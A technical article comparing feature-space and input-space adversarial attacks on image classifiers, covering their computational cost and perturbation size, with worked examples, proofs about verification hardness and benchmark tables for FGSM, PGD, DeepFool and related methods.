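# Adversarial attacks in feature space and in input space: computational cost and perturbation size

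## What the two kinds of search are and how they are compared

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. Image classifiers have been the main test case since 2013, when *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues) reported that the classifier AlexNet labelled photographs "ostrich" after changes that people could hardly see. The average change was about 0.0065 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

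Random noise does far less damage than adversarial changes. In the same work, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel to images of handwritten digits reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. With random noise of size 1, which left the digits barely readable, accuracy was still 51%. The damage depends more on the direction of the change than on its size, so an attacker has to search for a good direction.

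The search for an adversarial example can take place in input space or in feature space. Input space is the set of raw inputs that a classifier receives. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three colour channels per pixel, is a point in an input space of 150,528 dimensions. Feature space is the set of values that a hidden layer of a trained network can take, and it often has far fewer dimensions. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, has 2,048. Searching fewer dimensions may take less computation, but most attackers need an image, and a small change in features need not correspond to a small change in pixels.

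### The classifier and the two attack problems

Let x be an image, written as a list of d channel values between 0 and 1, and let y be its correct label. The hidden layers turn x into a feature vector φ(x), and a final linear layer gives every class c a score:

score of class c = w_c · φ(x) + b_c

The predicted label f(x) is the class with the highest score. Writing the classifier this way puts all the non-linearity in φ, so the boundary between two classes is flat in feature space but generally curved in input space. Searching in feature space is attractive mainly because a simple formula gives the distance to a flat boundary.

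A perturbation δ is the difference between the altered image and the original. The altered image x + δ is an adversarial example if f(x + δ) ≠ y and δ is small, as measured by a norm. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single channel of any pixel.

Attackers pose two different problems with these ingredients. The minimum-norm problem asks for the smallest change that works:

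minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

Szegedy and colleagues posed it in the ℓ2 norm, with a wrong label chosen in advance, and settled for approximate solutions because the exact one is hard to compute. The fixed-budget problem sets a limit ε and asks for the most damaging change within it:

maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ

L is the loss, a number that grows as the network's confidence in the correct label falls. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this the standard way to state what a robust classifier has to withstand. A fixed-budget search does not favor perturbations smaller than its limit. A reported perturbation of 8/255, a common ℓ∞ limit, is therefore usually the maximum allowed, and a much smaller change might have worked on many of the images.

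### One gradient step and many

The cheapest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived by treating the loss as linear near x. Under that approximation, adding δ raises the loss by δ · ∇ₓL, where ∇ₓL is the gradient, the list of rates at which the loss changes with each channel. An ℓ∞ limit lets every channel move by up to ε independently of the others. The rise is then largest when each channel moves the full distance in the direction of its own gradient's sign:

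x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The loss rises by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. That sum tends to grow with the number of channels while ε stays fixed, and Goodfellow and colleagues use this to explain why changes too small to see can fool a network. FGSM needs one forward and one backward run through the network to obtain the gradient. With ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, it made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. A change of a quarter of the brightness range is large, though these digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM is designed for speed and does not produce minimal perturbations.

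Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

The projection Π moves the point back to the nearest allowed one. Under an ℓ∞ limit, this only requires clipping each channel to stay within ε of its original value and between 0 and 1. Twenty steps need about twenty forward and twenty backward passes.

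Mądry and colleagues tested how much an attacker would gain by searching further. For each of five images from two small data sets, they started PGD at 100,000 random points inside the limit. The loss levelled off after a few steps, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attacker who relies on input gradients alone will do much better. If so, a search guided by features has little room to beat PGD on white-box success at the same pixel limit, and its advantage would have to lie in needing less computation or in fooling other models. Small images and one norm are narrow evidence for such a strong conjecture. In *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on vision systems, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025) describe a partial counterexample, an attack named LAFEAT that used gradients from hidden features and had higher success rates against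 defended networks than conventional attacks.

### Three meanings of "feature-space attack"

Guo and colleagues group manipulations of a classifier's hidden layers and of an image generator's codes as latent-space attacks, which they describe as more efficient and often more transferable than pixel attacks. These searches differ in what the attacker changes, what the attacker limits, and whether the search produces an image, so the class is too broad for a single judgment about efficiency.

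**Feature-objective attacks** change pixels and use features only to steer. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, took a source image x and a guide image g of another class, and looked for an image that resembles x in pixels and g in features. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, write the problem in a form equivalent to this:

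minimise ‖φ(x′) − φ(g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

The attacker varies an image's pixels and limits how much they change. The result is an ordinary image that anyone can submit to a classifier. The target features need not come from a real image, since the method in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) accepts any feature vector. Despite its title, *Feature Space Perturbations Yield More Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Inkawhich, Wen and colleagues, 2019) also perturbs an image, moving its features at one layer towards those of a target class.

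**Hidden-layer attacks** change the features themselves. Kumari, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Harnessing the Vulnerability of Latent Layers in Adversarially Trained Models*, split a network at a chosen layer into a lower part h and an upper part g, so that the full network is g(h(x)). They then pose the minimum-norm problem for the upper part alone:

minimise ‖η‖ subject to g(h(x) + η) giving a different label from g(h(x))

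A feature-space attack changes the features and limits the size of that change. It produces a feature vector, which an attacker who can only submit images cannot use. Kumari and colleagues therefore add inversion, a second search for a pixel change μ that brings h(x + μ) as close as possible to the perturbed features h(x) + η. An exact match may not exist, because the network's lower layers may not map any image to that feature vector. Even if a match exists, the image may be far from x.

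**Latent-code attacks** use a second network, in which an encoder E compresses the image x into a short code z = E(x) and a generator's decoder G turns codes back into images. The attacker looks for a nearby code z′ such that f(G(z′)) ≠ y. The limit usually applies to the change in the code, though an attacker can add one on the pixels. The decoder guarantees a usable image but not a small pixel change. Part of the final perturbation is reconstruction error, because G(E(x)) normally differs a little from x before any attack begins. *Generating Out of Distribution Adversarial Attack using Latent Space Poisoning* (2020) places its own method between the older families because it starts from a given source image, as pixel attacks do, and manipulates a code, as attacks built on image generators do.

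Malware research uses "feature space" differently, to mean a hand-made numerical description of a program, such as its byte statistics or header fields. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection* (Ling, Wu and colleagues, 2021) therefore classes ordinary pixel attacks on images as feature-space attacks.

### What the attacker can reach

In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients. FGSM and PGD both require white-box access. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs. A hidden-layer attack without inversion requires more than white-box knowledge, because the attacker must be able to overwrite values inside the running network.

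A black-box attacker can work by trial and error, submitting many slightly different images to the target. Alternatively, the attacker can build an example on a surrogate, a model open to inspection, and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer among six small digit classifiers. Their examples always fooled the model they were built on, but fooled the other models 2% to 87.1% of the time, depending on the pair. Examples nearly always succeed less often on the target than on the surrogate, a gap that *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability With an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019) attributes to overfitting the surrogate.

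Many feature-objective attacks, including the one by Inkawhich and colleagues, are designed to transfer to other models. A high transfer rate is weak evidence that the same attack would find a smaller perturbation on a model the attacker can inspect, so white-box and transfer results need separate comparisons.

### Measuring cost

The natural unit for gradient-based search is the pass, which is one forward or one backward run through a model. Counting steps is less reliable because a step may include extra passes. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) benchmarked more than 100 implementations of gradient attacks in *AttackBench* and found code that used two backward passes where one would do. The unit for search without gradients is the query, which is one request for the target's output. (Cinà and colleagues also use "query" for passes.) A transfer attack may run hundreds of passes on the surrogate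 and send a single query to the target.

Measuring seconds per image includes time that both counts leave out, such as the time a decoder takes, but the result depends on the hardware and the quality of the code. A pass through a large image generator can also take far longer than one through a small classifier.

### Measuring size

Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. In the 224-by-224 image, changing every channel of every pixel by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 size of about 12.2. Changing one channel of one pixel by half the brightness range gives 0.5 in both norms. This second perturbation is about 16 times larger than the first in ℓ∞ but about 24 times smaller in ℓ2.

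The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the average squared pixel change in decibels. For pixel values between 0 and 1, it equals 10 · log₁₀(d / ‖δ‖₂²), so a higher PSNR means a smaller change. The uniform change of 8/255 has a PSNR of about 30 decibels. For images of one fixed size, PSNR ranks perturbations exactly as ℓ2 does.

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images using the features of a trained network, and a lower value means the images are more alike. Guo and colleagues describe it as closer to human judgement than the traditional measures. However, LPIPS is itself a distance between features, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned against equating such distances with perception, because adversarial examples are pairs of images that look the same to people but differ greatly in a network's representation.

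Another weakness of distance in the attacked model's own features, ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, is that its scale is arbitrary. Multiplying every feature by ten and dividing the final layer's weights by ten leaves all scores and labels unchanged but makes every feature distance ten times larger. A similar problem arose in practice when Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks against perturbations of their hidden layers. Networks with unbounded hidden units learned very large activations, which made the perturbations small by comparison. Kumari and colleagues deal with scale by setting their hidden-layer limit in proportion to the average distance that pixel attacks move the features. This makes the limit meaningful within one layer of one network, but it does not make feature distances comparable with pixel distances.

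### Why one quantity has to stay fixed

Attacks can often find smaller perturbations by using more passes. When one attack uses more passes than another and finds a smaller perturbation, the two can be ranked only if either the number of passes or the perturbation size is held fixed. Cinà and colleagues limit each attack to 2,000 passes per image and record the smallest successful perturbation. For fixed-budget attacks, they also search for the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds, so that both kinds of attack can be compared by perturbation size. An attack receives an optimality score of 100 if, on every image, it matches the smallest perturbation found by any tested attack.

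The table gives three of their results for the ℓ∞ norm on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. APGD is a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and PDPGD is a minimum-norm attack.

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes | Runtime (seconds) | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 40 | 20 | 7.9 | 62.9 |
| PDPGD | 992 | 992 | 284.6 | 90.8 |
| APGD | 775 | 755 | 711.5 | 97.5 |

FGSM needs by far the least computation but finds much larger perturbations. APGD uses fewer passes than PDPGD but takes two and a half times as long, so their ranking depends on whether computation is measured in passes or in time.

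The other option is to fix the perturbation size and compare success, but which attack does best can then depend on the limit chosen. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a comparison of black-box attacks, found that several transfer attacks designed to disturb meaningful image content, including the feature-based FIA and NAA, need a larger norm limit to be effective, so a test at a small limit would make them look weak. It also found that transfer attacks that accumulate gradients from step to step became less effective as the number of rounds grew, so extra computation can reduce success.

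A comparison between PGD and a search in features or codes is fair only if it also counts the passes used for inversion or decoding and measures the perturbation on the finished image.

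## A two-feature classifier solved by hand

A classifier with two pixels and two features is small enough to solve exactly, so the two kinds of search can be compared at their true optima. Let the feature map be linear, φ(x) = Ax, with

A = diag(10, 1)

The first feature is then ten times the first pixel, and the second feature equals the second pixel. With two classes, the label depends only on the difference between their scores:

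s(x) = w · φ(x) + b, with w = (1, 1) and b = −5

Here w is the correct class's weight vector minus the other class's. The image x = (0.5, 1) has features (5, 1) and a margin s(x) of 1. A perturbation that lowers s to 0 produces a tie, and any further decrease changes the label.

### The shortest step in each space

In both spaces the attacker needs the shortest step v that lowers the score difference by the margin m, which means u · v = −m for some fixed vector u. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a dot product is never larger than the product of the two lengths, so m ≤ ‖u‖ · ‖v‖. Hence:

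shortest distance = m / ‖u‖, reached by the step v = −m u / ‖u‖²

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) proves the distance formula for any ℓp norm, with the ℓq norm of u as the divisor, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. With more than two classes, the attacker computes the distance to each rival class and takes the smallest, as in *DeepFool* (2015), an attack built on this formula.

In feature space, u is w, and the shortest step is (−0.5, −0.5), with length 1/√2 ≈ 0.707. In input space, a pixel step δ changes the score difference by w · Aδ = (Aᵀw) · δ, so u is Aᵀw = (10, 1), and the shortest step is about (−0.0990, −0.0099), with length 1/√101 ≈ 0.0995.

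Because the scale of the features is arbitrary, these two lengths cannot be compared directly. A fair comparison measures both steps in both spaces.

| Step | Length in pixels | Length in features |
|---|---|---|
| Best pixel step | 0.0995 | 0.990 |
| Best feature step | 0.502 | 0.707 |

Each step is the smaller of the two in the space where the attacker optimised it. The best feature step lowers both features by half a unit. This takes a pixel change of only 0.05 for the first feature but 0.5 for the second, so the pixel perturbation is about five times longer than necessary. The best pixel step puts nearly all of the change into the first pixel, where it has ten times the effect, but it moves the features 40% further than the best feature step does.

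The gap also appears when perturbations are measured in the ℓ∞ norm instead of by Euclidean length. The best pixel step then changes both pixels by 1/11 ≈ 0.091, which is the step FGSM would take with that perturbation limit. The best feature step still requires a pixel change of 0.5, 5.5 times as large.

The feature search takes slightly less computation at first. It needs only w, which the attacker can read from the final layer, while the pixel search needs the gradient of the score difference, Aᵀw, and therefore a backward pass. But after finding the feature step η, an attacker who wants an image has to solve Aδ = η for the pixel step δ. This is trivial when A is diagonal but can take a lot of computation for a deep network.

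### Why conversion cannot shorten the perturbation

The same ordering holds for every invertible matrix A. Converting the best feature step back to pixels gives a step of length m‖A⁻¹w‖ / ‖w‖². By Cauchy–Schwarz,

‖w‖² = (A⁻¹w) · (Aᵀw) ≤ ‖A⁻¹w‖ · ‖Aᵀw‖

and rearranging gives

m / ‖Aᵀw‖ ≤ m‖A⁻¹w‖ / ‖w‖²

The left side is the pixel optimum and the right side is the converted feature step. They are equal only when A⁻¹w and Aᵀw point the same way, which happens when AAᵀw is a multiple of w. If A only rotates and scales uniformly, this holds for every w. For diag(10, 1), it holds only when w lies along one of the axes, so that a single feature decides the label.

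The Kantorovich inequality, which *Ky Fan inequalities* (2011) states for positive-definite matrices, implies that the converted step is at most (κ + 1/κ)/2 times the optimum, where κ is the largest factor by which A stretches a vector divided by the smallest. With κ = 10 the limit is 5.05, and the example reaches it exactly. With κ = 1,000 the limit would be about 500.

Most image classifiers have fewer features than pixels, so A has no inverse. Many pixel steps may then produce the same feature step. The attacker would choose the shortest, and the inequality still holds. If no pixel step produces the desired feature step, the attacker cannot convert the feature-space attack into an input-space one.

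### Deep networks and the Jacobian

A deep network's feature map is not linear, but close to a given image it is approximately so:

φ(x + δ) ≈ φ(x) + Jδ

The Jacobian J is the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel channel. Replacing A with J gives the estimate m / ‖Jᵀw‖ for the distance to the boundary. Computing the exact distance is intractable, so Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018) use this estimate in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* to train networks whose boundaries lie further from the training images. They also apply it at hidden layers by taking the gradient with respect to each layer's values. At the last hidden layer the formula is exact, since only a linear layer follows.

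An attacker can convert a feature step into a pixel step using either the inverse of the Jacobian J or its transpose. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, show that the best feature step runs along the difference between two classes' weight vectors, then look for a pixel change that would produce it. Repeatedly inverting J is known to be unstable, and multiplying by Jᵀ is the popular alternative. An ordinary gradient attack already does this by the chain rule. When the correct class is well ahead, the gradient of the usual loss with respect to the features is the weight difference, and the backward pass multiplies it by Jᵀ. In the two-pixel example, the transpose turns the feature direction (1, 1) into (10, 1), the optimal pixel direction, while the inverse turns it into (0.1, 1). A pixel attack can therefore use the best feature direction without matching any particular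 feature vector.

The singular values of J measure how strongly the network stretches different pixel directions. Each singular value σᵢ comes with a pixel direction vᵢ and a feature direction uᵢ, both of length 1. A pixel step of length t along vᵢ moves the features by σᵢt along uᵢ. If cᵢ is the component of w along uᵢ, and all the relevant σᵢ are above zero, then:

shortest pixel step = m / √(Σ σᵢ²cᵢ²)

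converted feature step = m √(Σ cᵢ²/σᵢ²) / Σ cᵢ²

The matrix A has singular values 10 and 1, but those of real networks are far more uneven. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 channel values, *Neural Expansion* (2026) found only 10 to 15 singular values clearly above zero. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) says that a few directions commonly dominate in deep networks, and shows the leading values separating during the training of a simplified ten-layer network. The conversion divides by the singular values, so even a small component of w along a direction whose value is near zero can make the converted step enormous. If w lies almost entirely along directions of similar strength, the conversion adds little to the size of the perturbation.

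A large change in the features also does not guarantee a new label. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) builds perturbations meant to work on many images, using the pixel directions that change a hidden layer most. In the example, that direction is the first pixel alone, and moving along it reaches the boundary at a distance of 0.1, within 1% of the minimum distance. If w were (0, 1), moving in the same direction would never change the label, however far the features moved.

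### Where the linear picture fails

The estimate m / ‖Jᵀw‖ is reliable only if J stays roughly constant between the image and the boundary. Many networks use ReLU units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Within each of many small regions of input space, these networks are linear plus a constant, so J doesn't change. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) proves that the estimate equals the true minimum if the linearised boundary is no further away than the edge of the image's region. Beyond that edge J changes, and the estimate may be too large or too small.

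Recomputing J along the way does not fully solve the problem. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which introduced the FAB attack, notes that each step of such a search moves toward the boundary from the current point, and nothing keeps the search near the original image. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) also finds that such a search can miss the smallest perturbation. The simple formula also ignores the requirement that pixel values stay between 0 and 1, which FAB includes in each step.

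Still, there is some evidence that the linear approximation often holds over the relevant distances. Roth and colleagues followed the straight line from an image through its adversarial example and found that the features moved along the weight difference at a nearly constant rate over that range.

In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) tested how well feature distance predicts pixel distance in 32 networks trained to resist attacks. They ranked test images by pixel distance to the boundary, estimated with FAB, and by score margin, which is proportional to feature distance if all pairs of class weight vectors are equally far apart. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.28 to 0.85 and was below 0.68 for only two networks. The score margin, which takes one forward pass to compute, is therefore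 often enough to tell which images are easiest to attack.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that the rankings agree when the feature map preserves distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions perpendicular to the boundary. That would be sufficient, but the two-pixel example shows that it is not necessary. In that example, both distances are proportional to the margin, so the rankings agree perfectly even though the converted feature step is five times too long. A high rank correlation is therefore useful for picking vulnerable images, but it is weak evidence that feature steps convert efficiently into pixel steps.

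### Restricting the search to a decoder's images

A latent-code attack considers only images that a decoder can produce. These are a subset of all images, and the minimum over a subset can never be lower than the minimum over the whole set. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, write r_in for the smallest label-changing perturbation that stays among a generator's images and r_unc for the smallest of any kind, so that

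r_unc(x) ≤ r_in(x)

In the example, a decoder that could vary only the first pixel would need a change of 0.1, and one that could vary only the second would need a change of 1, both larger than 0.0995.

If a search over codes finds a smaller perturbation than a pixel search did for the same image, classifier and norm, the pixel search must have stopped short of the minimum. This can happen because practical searches have limited passes and can get stuck. Finding the smaller perturbation would be a real advantage for the search over codes, but it would not mean that smaller perturbations exist among the decoder's images than elsewhere. Both perturbations must be measured from the original image, not from the decoder's reconstruction. The same reasoning applies to any method that ends with an image, including feature-objective attacks and hidden-layer attacks with inversion.

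In practice, how much the restriction lengthens the perturbation depends on the decoder. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, slightly changed each entry of an image's code, decoded the results, and took the plane spanned by the resulting changes in the image. They then ran PGD with every step confined to that plane. The average ℓ2 perturbation was 3.6 times as long as with unrestricted PGD on handwritten digits, 6.2 times on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 times on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. When they kept every step perpendicular to the plane, the perturbations were only 1% to 3% longer than the unrestricted ones.

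The smaller number of dimensions may account for much of this penalty. If the boundary is linear, confining a search to a randomly oriented plane with k of the n input dimensions lengthens the shortest step to the boundary by a factor of about √(n/k). This factor is 7.0, 4.9 and 6.5 for the three planes that Shamir and colleagues used, and the penalties they measured are similar in size. The confined search also took steps ten times as long and stopped at its first success, so it could overshoot the boundary by more, particularly on CIFAR-10.

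Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, used synthetic letters whose true generator they knew. The nearest image the generator could produce to an ordinary adversarial example was almost always the unaltered original, so the perturbation was nearly perpendicular to the set of images the generator could produce. They also found that adversarial examples within this set were significantly harder to obtain than ordinary ones.

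### Bounds in latent space and in image space

Fawzi and colleagues also prove that most codes and images must lie close to a label change, whatever the classifier. They assume that images come from a generator g applied to a code z, whose entries are independent draws from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. Let r_Z be the length of the smallest change to the code that changes the label of the generated image. If no class covers more than half of the probability, then

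P(r_Z ≤ t) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−t²/2)

For t = 2 the right side is 0.83, so a change of length at most 2 is enough for at least 83% of codes. A typical code with 100 entries has length about 10, five times that.

The proof uses the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all regions with a given probability, a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, has the least probability just outside its border. A classifier that divides the code space with flat boundaries therefore leaves the fewest codes close to a label change. This bound requires Gaussian codes but no assumption about the classifier's form or the generator's smoothness.

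Bounding the change in the image requires a smooth generator, because otherwise a tiny change in the code could produce a completely different picture. In the simplest case, the distance between two generated images is at most L times the distance between their codes. The bound then becomes

P(r_in ≤ η) ≥ 1 − √(π/2) · e^(−(η/L)²/2)

so at least 83% of images lie within 2L of a label change. It applies to r_unc as well, since r_unc is never larger. Fawzi and colleagues show that no bound valid for every classifier could be much tighter for unrestricted perturbations. Given any classifier, they build another that assigns each image the label of the nearest generated image, and for this new classifier r_unc is at least half of r_in. For real images, which a generator only approximates, their bound on the average r_unc grows by the approximation error.

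Both bounds prove that nearby label changes exist, but they don't provide a way to find them or show how much computation the search would take. To see how close real classifiers come to these bounds, Fawzi and colleagues trained generators with 100-entry codes on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and estimated all three distances using DeepFool. The table gives the distance within which a quarter of the generated images change label, as a percentage of the average length of a code (for r_Z) or of an image (for the other two).

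| Data set and classifier | r_Z | r_in | r_unc |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, theoretical bound | 1.6 | 36 | 36 |
| SVHN, LeNet | 0.61 | 3.3 | 0.39 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 0.61 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-101 | 0.66 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, theoretical bound | 1.6 | 10 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.020 |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet trained against attacks | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.20 |

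The latent bound differs from the measured distances by a factor of about two to six. The image bound is 11 to 21 times larger than the measured r_in, which Fawzi and colleagues attribute partly to a cautious estimate of the generator's smoothness. Restricting the perturbed images to those the generator can produce roughly doubled the perturbation for ResNet-101 and made it about 30 times larger for the ordinary Wide ResNet. For the Wide ResNet, a 0.30% change in the code changed the image by 0.59%, when a 0.020% change to the image would have been enough.

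## Finding the smallest pixel change with gradients

Fawzi and colleagues measured distances to the label boundary with DeepFool, which only approximates the smallest perturbation. For a network built from ReLU units, an exact answer is possible in principle. If every unit is fixed as on (passing its input through) or off (returning zero), the network is linear, and finding the nearest boundary point in the ℓ∞ norm is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly. But a network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, roughly 10⁹⁰, which is too many to solve one by one.

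### Why the exact minimum is hard to compute

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that no polynomial-time method works for every ReLU network unless P = NP. The proof turns 3-SAT, a known hard problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula has k true-or-false variables and n clauses. Each clause lists three variables or negated variables, at least one of which must be true. The problem is to decide whether some assignment satisfies every clause.

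The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negated variable becomes 1 − x. For a clause with entries q₁, q₂ and q₃, one ReLU computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

which is 1 if any entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The sum of the y values reaches n only if the assignment satisfies every clause.

Pixels can also take values between 0 and 1, which the construction has to exclude. The expression that Katz and colleagues print for this purpose also accepts 0.5, but this can be fixed with two ReLUs that compute |x − ½|, which equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1. Adding 2|x − ½| for every input to the sum of the y values gives a score that can reach n + k only at a satisfying assignment. If a classifier changes its label when the score reaches n + k, a uniformly grey image, with every pixel at ½, has an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of ½ exactly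 when the formula has a solution. A fast method for finding minimum distances would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

Approximating the minimum distance is also hard, at least in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes. In *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can return a guaranteed lower bound that is within a factor of (1 − o(1)) · ln n of the true minimum for every network with n neurons, where o(1) is a quantity that vanishes as n grows. For 10,000 neurons, ln n is about 9. The theorem does not cover ℓ2 or ℓ∞. Like the result of Katz and colleagues, it is a worst-case theorem, and trained networks may be easier than the ones in the proofs.

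### What exact verifiers can handle

Practical verifiers avoid most of the 2ⁿ cases by computing bounds. Suppose the input to a ReLU can range from l to u over all allowed perturbations, with l below zero and u above it. Weng and colleagues enclose the ReLU between two parallel lines:

u/(u − l) · z ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

Carrying these lines through the network layer by layer gives a lower bound on the correct class's lead and takes about as much computation as a forward pass. If the bound is positive, no allowed perturbation changes the label. If it is negative, such a perturbation may or may not exist, so a method called branch and bound splits the problem in two, fixing one undecided ReLU on in one half and off in the other. This tightens the bounds in each half, and the splitting continues until the verifier has proved every part safe or found an adversarial example.

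Reluplex splits in a similar way but builds on the simplex method for linear programs. In 2017 it could handle aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 ReLUs. Weng and colleagues report that a single check on such a network could take hours, and that on handwritten digits Reluplex was feasible only for networks with fewer than about 100 neurons.

Verifiers now work on much larger networks, though with time limits and for carefully chosen questions. The winner of the 2026 verification competition, α,β-CROWN, combines bounds of this kind with branch and bound on a GPU. The benchmarks in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) include networks for TinyImageNet, a small-image version of ImageNet, and VGG-16, an ImageNet classifier with about 138 million weights, though the tools may not reach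 an answer for every image. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) applies branch and bound to TinyImageNet and downscaled ImageNet classifiers with a limit of 600 seconds, but much of that work concerns networks trained to be easy to verify. *FocusBranch* (2026), which considers attacks that may change only a few pixels by any amount, verified 2,799 of 3,189 cases, including 99.8% of the three-pixel cases. It tested its largest network only on three-pixel attacks, where the bounds were already loose.

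These tools therefore have no single maximum network size, because the way a network was trained and the size of the allowed perturbation matter as much as the number of neurons. Branch and bound always finishes in principle, but *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) points out that a time limit makes it incomplete in practice. The tools also answer a yes-or-no question for only one perturbation limit at a time, so finding the minimum perturbation takes several runs at different limits. If a run times out, the minimum is known only to within a range.

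### Penalty methods

Gradient attacks give up the guarantee in exchange for speed. The earliest, by Szegedy and colleagues, replaced the requirement that the label change with a penalty. For a chosen wrong label t, it looks for the perturbation that minimises

c · ‖δ‖ + L(x + δ, t)

while keeping pixel values between 0 and 1. The optimiser is L-BFGS, which uses past gradients to estimate how the loss curves. A large c favours small perturbations that may fail, and a small c favours success at a greater distance. The attacker has to repeat the search with different values of c and keep the smallest perturbation that works.

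Carlini and Wagner's attack, from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, uses a penalty that disappears once the attack succeeds. In its form for any wrong label, it minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · max(0, score of the correct class − highest other score)

To keep pixels in range, the attack writes the altered image as ½(tanh v + 1) and searches over v, which can take any value, so an ordinary gradient optimiser can do the search. The attack must still search over c, which takes many gradient computations. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) reports 90,000 per image on CIFAR-10, or about 180,000 passes.

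### DeepFool's repeated linearisation

DeepFool needs no penalty weight. It treats the classifier as linear around the current image, takes the shortest step to the boundary of that linear classifier, and repeats from the new point until the label changes. For two classes with score difference s, each step is

xᵢ₊₁ = xᵢ − s(xᵢ) · ∇s(xᵢ) / ‖∇s(xᵢ)‖²

With more than two classes, each step takes a separate backward pass for every rival class that DeepFool considers.

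On a linear classifier, a single DeepFool step gives the exact minimum, but when the boundary is curved, the perturbation can be too long. For example, let the score difference for a two-pixel image be s(p, q) = 1 − p − 2q², and suppose the image starts at (0, 0.5), where s = 0.5 and the gradient is (−1, −2). DeepFool steps to (0.1, 0.7), where s = −0.08. The label has changed, so the search stops. The perturbation has length 0.224, which is 15% longer than the distance of 0.195 to the nearest boundary point, at about (0.067, 0.683). Most of the excess comes from overshooting, since shortening the step until it just touches the boundary reduces its length to 0.196. The remaining 0.6% comes from the step's direction, which does not meet the boundary at a right angle as the shortest perturbation would.

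Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found both faults in real networks, and the error in direction was far larger than in this example. They measured the cosine of the angle between DeepFool's perturbation and the perpendicular to the boundary, which would be 1 for a minimal perturbation. The cosine averaged 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a Wide ResNet.

Their own attack, SuperDeepFool, runs DeepFool until the label changes, computes the gradient w of the score difference at that point, and keeps only the part of the perturbation that lies along w. If the reduced perturbation no longer changes the label, the attack repeats both stages. The table gives their results for two networks without adversarial training. Each gradient computation requires one backward pass and usually one forward pass. FMN is a newer attack that adjusts its perturbation limit as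 it runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: gradients | CIFAR-10: median ℓ2 | ImageNet: gradients | ImageNet: median ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 14 | 0.26 | 23 | 0.31 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 90,000 | 0.12 | 82,667 | 0.21 |
| FMN | 100 | 0.11 | 1,000 | 0.10 |
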